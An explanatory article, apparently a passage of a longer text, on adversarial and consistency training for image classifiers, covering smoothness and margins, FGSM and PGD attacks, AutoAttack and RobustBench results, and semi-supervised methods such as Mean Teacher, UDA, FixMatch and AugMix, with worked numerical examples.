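# Adversarial training and consistency training: smoothing classifiers against small input changes

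## What does it mean for a classifier to be smooth?

Adversarial training and consistency training both teach a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to keep the same answer when an input changes slightly. Adversarial training uses the most damaging change that a search can find within a fixed limit. Consistency training uses changes that do not depend on the classifier's weak points, such as random noise or a shift in colour. Researchers developed both methods mainly on images, and they say that both make the classifier, or its decision boundary, "smoother". That word covers several properties that do not always occur together, and a classifier with one of them can still mislabel a photograph after a change that nobody can see.

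The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, which labelled it correctly. They then moved the input values up or down by 0.007, each in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. The label changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, with no visible change to the image, a result reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The shift is about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, which is too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). The example is therefore better evidence about the classifier's function than about what an attacker could do with an image file.

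In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every image they tried, on every deep network they studied, they could produce a near-copy that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, all the altered images were classified as "ostrich". These errors were surprising because the networks classified the original images correctly, and researchers had assumed that a small enough change to a training image would not change the answer.

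### Boundaries, margins and norms

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the original panda image, the loss is 0.55. For the altered image, where "gibbon" got 99.3% and "panda" at most 0.7%, the loss is at least 4.96. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes an image to raise the loss on that image.

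Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as dividing this space into regions with one label each. The decision boundary is the set of points where regions with different labels meet. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point on that boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that flips its label. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead defines the margin for a whole dataset, as the distance from the boundary to the closest example. The "logit margin" is the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score. It is a distance between outputs, so a large logit margin does not guarantee that the image is far from the boundary.

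The literature mostly uses two measures of distance between inputs. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and they change by (+2, −1, +2). The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity", or max norm) of this change is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 2. Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. The change (+2, +2, +2) has an ℓ∞ norm of 2 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.46, while both norms of (0, 0, +3) are 3. An ℓ∞ limit of 2 therefore allows only the first of these changes, and an ℓ2 limit of 3 allows only the second.

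The perturbation set of a method or test is the set of input changes it allows. For a three-pixel grayscale image, the allowed images form a cube around the original under an ℓ∞ limit and a ball under an ℓ2 limit. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so they write limits as fractions. For example, "ℓ∞, 8/255" means that each pixel value may change by up to 8 steps on the original 0-to-255 scale.

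Real images have far more than three pixels, and the number of dimensions is much of the reason small changes can alter a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Shifting each of n values by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, the score rises by a negligible 0.0002 with three values. With 150,000 values, roughly the number GoogLeNet takes in, the same shift per value raises the score by 10.5, enough to turn 99% confidence in one of two classes into 99% confidence in the other.

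### Three things "smoothing the boundary" can mean

In one sense, a classifier is smooth if its output changes slowly near the data. The usual measure is the local Lipschitz constant. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier as L-locally Lipschitz around an image, at radius r, if moving the image by any distance d up to r never changes any of the classifier's scores by more than L × d. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines both a local constant and a global one, which has to hold between any two inputs, including static that no camera would produce.

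Another meaning is that the boundary lies far from the data, so the margins are large. A third is that the boundary has low curvature, meaning it bends little. A straight boundary has zero curvature no matter how close it is to the data.

A classifier whose output changes slowly can still have a small margin, as an example with one input shows. Let x be the brightness of one pixel, between 0 and 1, and let the score be f(x) = x − 0.5. The classifier answers "light" when the score is positive and "dark" when it is negative. The score changes slowly, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the decision boundary is at 0.5. A training example with brightness 0.51 and the label "light" has a margin, or distance from the boundary, of 0.01, so darkening it by 0.02 flips the answer. Multiplying the score by 0.001 makes the output a thousand times flatter but doesn't change the boundary or the margin.

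Dividing the size of an example's score by the slope gives a distance within which the answer cannot flip. This distance is 0.01 / 1 = 0.01 for the example at 0.51, but 0.4 for an example at 0.9. Yang and colleagues prove a lemma of this form for two classes. If the score is 1/r-locally Lipschitz within radius r of an example, and at the example it has the right sign and is at least 1 in size, then every point within r gets the right label. The example at 0.51 fails the size condition once the slope and the allowed change are put on the lemma's scale.

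Their measurements on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, suggest that this matters outside toy cases. A network trained with a penalty on steep gradients had an average local Lipschitz constant of 28.5, and an adversarially trained network had 26.2, so the two were about equally smooth by that measure. Under attack, the first network classified 21.3% of test images correctly and the second 43.5%. Consistent with the lemma, the gradient-penalised network's scores may have been closer to the switching point, but these figures alone cannot confirm it.

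Conversely, a classifier can be confident and correct on an image while its scores change steeply around it. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point, yet still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant around it. In trained networks, though, the margin can still indicate how far an input is from the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports a correlation of up to 0.86 between the two in some robust classifiers, but notes that Lipschitz continuity in a network's feature extractor, the layers before its final scores, does not guarantee such agreement.

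A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that a classifier is smooth, but a large one may mean little. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) points out that the function may be steep only at a few isolated spots that make up a vanishing share of the space. Calculating the constant directly is also often computationally intractable, according to *Complexity Matters* (2024). Yang and colleagues estimated theirs by searching around each test image for the steepest change and averaging the results, but such a search can miss a steeper change.

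Curvature has the least direct connection with robustness. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. When they penalised that curvature directly, without adversarial training, they got comparable robustness by the tests of the time. Low curvature and robustness therefore tend to occur together in neural networks, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state that how easily a classifier can be fooled on a given image depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. Even a classifier with a perfectly flat boundary can be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one such classifier, a logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% after an ℓ∞ change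 of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

All of this concerns smoothness in the input. Smoothness in the weights is a separate property, which describes how little the output changes when the weights change and the image stays the same. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) gives this property its own Lipschitz constant.

### Measuring a change in the answer: KL divergence

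Many training methods need a number for how much a classifier's whole answer has changed, including its confidence. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For probabilities p before the change and q after it, the formula is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p / q),

with one term for each class. Say that a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on a clean photograph, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a noisy copy. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is also lopsided: starting from the noisy copy and comparing it with the clean photograph gives 0.31, so a paper has to state which way round it computes the divergence.

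In this example the label stayed "cat" throughout. If the classifier's probability of "cat" for another photograph falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. As in the one-pixel case, the output changes very slowly but the decision boundary is very close. A method that reduces average KL divergence can have almost no effect on examples like this one.

### Four tests of accuracy

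These quantities don't measure accuracy. A useless classifier that gives every image the same output, "panda", has a Lipschitz constant of zero, no decision boundary, and zero KL divergence between its outputs for any two images. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) links local Lipschitzness directly to stability, which is whether the answer stays the same, and only through stability to whether the answer is correct under attack. Experiments therefore have to count correct answers, which they do under four different conditions.

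Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. It tests the classifier only at each image, not at nearby inputs, so it can be high even when small changes to the images cause errors. A network that Yang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attack within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

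The next test is accuracy under the kind of perturbation used in training. Accuracy under worst-case perturbations is called robust accuracy, and strictly it should count an image as correct only if every point in the perturbation set gets the right label. Nobody can check every point, so researchers run an attack, a search for a damaging change, and count the images that still get the right label. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look better than it is. The test is much easier to pass when the training perturbations are random. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, until a person could hardly read them, and half of the digits still got the right label. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed against the particular classifier, made it mislabel every digit.

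Robustness to the perturbations used in training does not guarantee robustness to others. If a classifier withstands every attack within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, its answer is constant inside a small cube around each test image but may change outside it. Shifting a picture of a black fence against a white sky one pixel to the left changes pixels along the edges by the full 255 steps, about thirty-two times the limit, though any person would call it the same picture. A stronger version of the same attack, at 16/255, also falls outside the cube. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that in experiments, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes did not necessarily improve robustness to changes measured by other norms.

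The last test is accuracy in a new domain, such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs, or scans from a hospital that contributed no training data. Part of the difficulty is that the images can differ by far more than the 8/255 limit. Turning a mid-grey background white shifts each of its pixels by about 127 steps, or about sixteen times that limit, and a pencil sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one in nearly every pixel. But a new domain can also change which features go with which label. For example, one hospital might use a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and that scanner might print a large mark in the corner of each image. A classifier could learn to diagnose from the mark. No change of 8/255 per pixel would erase it, so the classifier could be accurate on that hospital's test scans and give the same answers under attack, noise and blur, but fail at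 another hospital whose portable scanner prints no mark.

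## How does adversarial training work?

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images altered to fool it, each paired with its original label.

Szegedy and colleagues tried adversarial training in the paper that reported the problem. They used an optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They kept a pool of these altered images of digits, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data of a small network. The search was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method, and trained on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and altered images. On handwritten digits altered by this method, their network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this with the same one-step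 attack they had used in training, and a stronger attack might have found more errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues stated the goal as a single formula and trained against a stronger, multi-step attack. Most later work builds on their version.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

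min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set, δ is one change from that set, and E is the average over the data. The inner "max" is the attacker's problem of finding the change to each image that gives the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer "min" is the problem of adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those changed images. If S contained only the zero change, the formula would describe ordinary training.

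The formula affects the margin, although it has no explicit smoothness term. When the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has a probability above one half, so the classifier must be right. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, the classifier therefore labels every image in the perturbation set correctly, and the decision boundary lies entirely outside the set. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum.

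Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program searches for damaging changes and then updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut by showing that, under certain conditions, the direction that lowers the loss at the worst image also lowers the worst-case loss. These conditions don't hold in practice, because standard networks' functions have kinks and the search finds the worst image only approximately. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

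"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a network needs to be larger to be robust. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the squares around them, which represent the allowed changes to each point. A boundary that avoids every square has to be more complicated. Some small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images.

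### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one move:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the full limit ε in that direction, as in the panda example.

Take a classifier for images with three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.1, and a positive score means "cat". The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. One image of a cat has pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.3):

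- The score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the probability of "cat" is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60.
- The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.55) times the weights, or (−0.90, +1.35, −0.45), with signs (−, +, −).
- With ε = 0.1, the altered image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2).
- Its score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4. The probability of "cat" drops to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the label flips.

Adversarial training updates the weights on the altered image, still labelled "cat". One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about (2.24, −2.70, 1.12) and the constant to 0.70. The altered image then scores 0.47, with a loss of 0.49, and the classifier labels it correctly. Because the weights have kept their signs, this image still has the highest loss of any within the limit, so the classifier now labels all the others correctly too.

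That last inference works because the score is a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single sign step finds the exact worst case for such a score. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a full-size step can miss the peak in the loss. Suppose the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter, peaks at a shift of 5, and returns to its starting value at a shift of 8. FGSM with a limit of 8 shifts the pixel by the full 8, so it skips the peak and doesn't raise the loss.

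### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any image that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel separately. With a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step would take it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. Implementations also keep every pixel within the valid range from 0 to 255.

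For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the limit at 8/255 and took 7 steps of size 2/255 from a random starting point within the limit. They took 20 steps in their hardest test. A widely used test setting now takes 100 steps of the same size within the same limit, and is the default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework.

Measured accuracy depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network was the same each time, so accuracy fell only because the attack searched better.

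### Why weak attacks made defences look strong

Even a long PGD search can miss the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation set and the search may climb one when another is higher. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

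Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to the maximum loss in practice. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Other defences could make the gradient useless, which stops a gradient-based search from finding the damaging images but does not remove them. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another, withstood the attacks known at the time, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that stronger attacks defeated it.

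The problem was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Some defences passed the image through an operation with no useful gradient, such as a non-differentiable filter. The attack ran the real filter when computing the answer, but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. Other defences transformed the image at random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training did not rely on unusable gradients, and the network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack.

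Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for anyone testing a defence. A multi-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who cannot. With no limit on the change, the attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the attack's search is probably stuck.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

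In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two reasons standard PGD can fail even without a deliberate trick. One is the fixed step size. In the earlier example, with the peak at a shift of 5, steps of 2 from zero would reach 2, 4 and 6, then alternate between 4 and 6. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

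The other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it can push the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with a similar problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

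As a remedy, they proposed a loss based on a ratio of logit differences. For a correctly classified image with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ in descending order, the loss is −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃). Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. The loss reaches zero at the decision boundary, where the top two logits are equal.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with settings that stay the same for every model:

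- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores, so broken gradients do not affect it.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it to retest 49 published models whose answers involved no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

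RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because no standard attack measures these reliably. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for particular models, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy found for each. AutoAttack was still the benchmark's standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

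### Cost, and two ways to overfit

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. Training with 7-step PGD therefore takes about eight times as much computation per epoch (one run through the training data) as ordinary training, while training with FGSM takes about twice as much.

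Single-step training takes less compute but can fail suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under PGD collapses during training, often to nearly zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Training has left the network with errors that one large step misses, much like the peak at a shift of 5. Mądry and colleagues saw a related failure at large limits, where their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the one-step examples and had no robustness against PGD.

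Whether one-step training fails depends on the size of the limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At a limit of 8/255, a one-step method with added noise reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to 10-step PGD's 23.78%. At 32/255, the one-step method scored 0.00% and 10-step PGD scored 4.13%. A one-step method modified to prevent this collapse scored 3.46%, so a single step can work with such a modification.

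Training with many steps does not prevent robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Robust accuracy on test images rises early in training and then declines, while the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. The network is still becoming more robust around the training images, but this no longer carries over to new ones. A simple remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights from the point where it was highest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a similar rule for their digit classifier. They decided when to stop by the error on adversarial held-out images, because it was still changing after the error on clean ones had levelled off.

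### Where robust accuracy stands

More training images should help a network that overfits, and since 2021 most of the gains on CIFAR-10 have come with added images from generative models. The table gives selected results from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for its width.

| Work | Network | Added training images | Robust accuracy |
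|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
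| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The three results for WideResNet-70-16 are the best indication of how much generated images help, although the training recipes may differ in other ways. Adding 100 million images came with a gain of about 9 points. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues gained nearly 5 more points with half as many images from a better generator, so image quality seems to matter as well as quantity.

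The next gain was smaller and took more resources. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) gained 3 points by using six times as many generated images as Wang and colleagues and a deeper network. A smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, trained with the same number of images as the larger one, reached 71.59%, which is above Wang and colleagues' result with half the width. The larger network therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the final score.

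This appears to remain the best result on the leaderboard. A copy of it from April 2026 lists no CIFAR-10 model published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) instead gives the top figure as 75.28%, for a version of the same network with MeanSparse, a component that filters its internal features. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the result for the original network. Higher results may exist outside RobustBench, but they would need the same scrutiny.

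Even the best network, at 73.71%, misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, including the 6.32% that it gets wrong without an attack. Accuracy under attack is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, with the same limit, the top entry is another network from Wang and colleagues, at 42.66%. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RobustBench halves the limit to 4/255, and the 30 models that Bunzel surveyed averaged 46.69%.

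## How does consistency training work?

Consistency training compares two of the classifier's own outputs, so it can use unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, needs a label for every image because the attack is designed to raise the loss on the true class. Researchers developed much of consistency training for semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

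### The loss

The basic loss has two terms:

L = L₀(f(x), y) + λ × D(f(u), f(u′))

L₀ is the ordinary supervised loss on an image x with label y. In the second term, u is any image, labelled or not, and u′ is a changed copy of it. D measures how far apart the model's outputs for u and u′ are, for example by KL divergence or squared difference, and λ is the weight on that distance.

The second term does not contain the label y, so it depends only on the two outputs and cannot teach the classifier what a cat is. A classifier that gives every image the same output has a consistency loss of zero, and only the supervised term penalizes it. If that output assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes, the cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, on each labelled image.

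In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) found that if the weight on the consistency term rose too fast, their network easily got stuck producing outputs that did not classify the data in any meaningful way. They therefore started the weight at zero and raised it over the first 80 epochs.

Data augmentation also trains on changed copies, but it gives each copy the original's label and computes L₀(f(x′), y). It therefore needs labels, and it penalises wrong answers. Suppose a classifier outputs the same probabilities for an image and its copy, with 0.2 on the true class. The augmentation loss on the copy is 1.61, while the consistency loss is zero. Several of the designs below combine the two methods by also augmenting their labelled images.

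### How the designs developed

Training can shrink the distance between two outputs by moving either of them. Many designs treat one output as a fixed target by stopping its gradient, so that only the other output moves.

**Stability training**, described in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016), aims to make classifiers give steady answers on compressed, resized and cropped images. In one example, a network gave "fox" 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart. The method makes a changed copy of each image by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel, then trains the network to match its output on the copy to its output on the clean image. The paper does not describe stopping the gradient through the clean image's output, so training can move both outputs.

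Stability training computes the supervised loss only on the clean image, because ordinary augmentation with the same noise made the network underfit. On an image-ranking task, the score of the network trained with augmentation fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with a noise level of 0.1 and 5,065 with 0.2. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019), Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff later compared the two approaches on ImageNet and found that stability training matched or beat augmentation for specific transformations.

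Laine and Aila extended the comparison to unlabelled images. Their Π-model ("pi-model") passes each image through the network twice, each time with different random shifts, noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The loss is the squared difference between the two outputs. Each output acts as the target for the other, and gradients flow through both.

*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that a target from a single noisy pass can change quickly. Laine and Aila's second method, temporal ensembling, instead sets each image's target to a running average of the network's outputs for that image in earlier epochs, and holds it fixed. The drawback is that each target changes only once per epoch.

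**Mean Teacher.** Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the weights instead of the outputs. They keep two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights θ′ follow the student's weights θ:

θ′ₜ = α × θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) × θₜ

In Mean Teacher, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and α sets how slowly that average changes. With α at 0.999, the setting used for most of training, a student weight that jumps from 0.50 to 0.60 moves the teacher's from 0.5000 to 0.5001. Both networks receive noisy versions of the same image. The student is trained to match the teacher's output, and gradients update only the student. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, training on 250 labeled images alone gave an error rate of 27.8%. The Π-model reduced it to 9.7% and Mean Teacher to 4.4%.

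**UDA.** Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, concentrated on the changes to the input. They replaced simple noise with the strongest augmentations from supervised learning. For images they used RandAugment, which picks random operations from a standard image-processing library. For text they used back-translation, from English into French and back, which produces a paraphrase. (Later work applies consistency losses to language-model prompts.)

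UDA computes the target with a fixed copy of the current weights, using either the original input or a cropped or flipped version of it. No gradient passes through the target. On CIFAR-10, UDA ignores images for which the target's highest probability is 0.8 or lower. It also sharpens the target by dividing the logits by 0.4, which would turn probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 into 0.97 and 0.03.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified this further. The network first classifies a weakly changed copy of an image, flipped or shifted by up to 12.5%. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes a pseudo-label, which the loss uses as the true label. The network then learns to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Gradients flow only through the distorted copy, since the pseudo-label is a fixed class.

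Take a small batch with one labelled and two unlabelled images, and three classes:

- The labelled image shows a cat. The network gives its weakly changed copy "cat" 0.80, so the supervised loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22.
- The first unlabelled image gets "dog" 0.97 on its weak copy, which passes the threshold. Its distorted copy gets "cat" 0.50, "dog" 0.40 and "ship" 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92.
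- The second unlabelled image gets "cat" 0.70 on its weak copy. That is below the threshold, so the image adds nothing.
- The average over both unlabelled images is 0.46. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.68.

For the first unlabelled image, the update raises the distorted copy's "dog" score and lowers its other two scores, and it would do the same if the photograph showed a cat.

Sohn and colleagues used batches of 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. They did not need to raise λ gradually, perhaps because few predictions reach 0.95 early in training. Their method depended on the contrast between weak and strong changes. In a test with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, using weak changes on both sides gave accuracy that peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Using strong changes on both sides made training diverge.

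Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) returned to the aim of stability training in *AugMix*, using labels for every image. They wanted classifiers to withstand kinds of image damage that were absent from training, so they left noise and blur out of their augmentations.

AugMix makes two changed copies of each image. For each copy, it runs the original through three chains of one to three random operations, averages the three results with random weights, and blends that average with the original. The blending keeps the copy from drifting too far from a realistic image. The supervised loss uses only the original, and the consistency term compares all three outputs with their average, M:

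JS = ⅓ × ( KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M) )

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the three outputs give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and "dog" the rest, then their average M gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The KL divergences of the three outputs from M are 0.23, 0 and 0.18, which average to 0.14. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the outputs alike, and unlike KL divergence it has an upper limit, so one very bad copy cannot dominate the loss. The published algorithm lets gradients flow through all three outputs, so training can change any of them.

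### Why a few labels can be enough

The usual explanation is the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same dense group of data tend to share a label. If so, a good decision boundary runs through the gaps between groups, and unlabelled images can help locate those gaps.

Suppose the unlabelled images for the earlier one-pixel classifier form two groups, with brightness from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9. Only two images are labelled, "dark" at 0.35 and "light" at 0.9. A boundary halfway between them, at 0.625, falls inside the second group. Shifts of up to 0.05 then flip the answer for images between 0.6 and 0.675, and the consistency loss penalises these flips. A boundary at 0.5 fits both labels and avoids every flip.

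Xie and colleagues describe the same process as a graph. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if an augmentation can turn one into the other. Ordinary augmentation spreads a label only to the direct neighbours of a labelled image, while consistency training can spread it to every image connected to that one, directly or through other images. In their 15-point illustration, strong augmentation alone determines the labels of 9 points, and adding consistency training determines all 15.

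The argument also gives a rough estimate of how many labels a task needs. If the images fall into k connected groups of equal size and we label m images at random, the chance that a new image belongs to a group with no label is (1 − 1/k)^m. With 40 labels, that chance is 1.5% for 10 groups and 67% for 100. Stronger augmentations reduce k by joining groups together, but the argument depends on them never changing an image's true class. Horizontal flips are safe for cats and dogs but not for digits, and Sohn and colleagues used them on every dataset except SVHN, which contains images of digits.

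### When labels spread correctly, and when they do not

The graph argument takes the labels that spread to be right, but pseudo-labels are partly wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that training can correct many of the errors. They call two images neighbours if an allowed change to one can produce the same picture as an allowed change to the other. The theorem has three main assumptions:

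- **Separation.** An allowed change can carry an image into another class for at most a small share μ of images.
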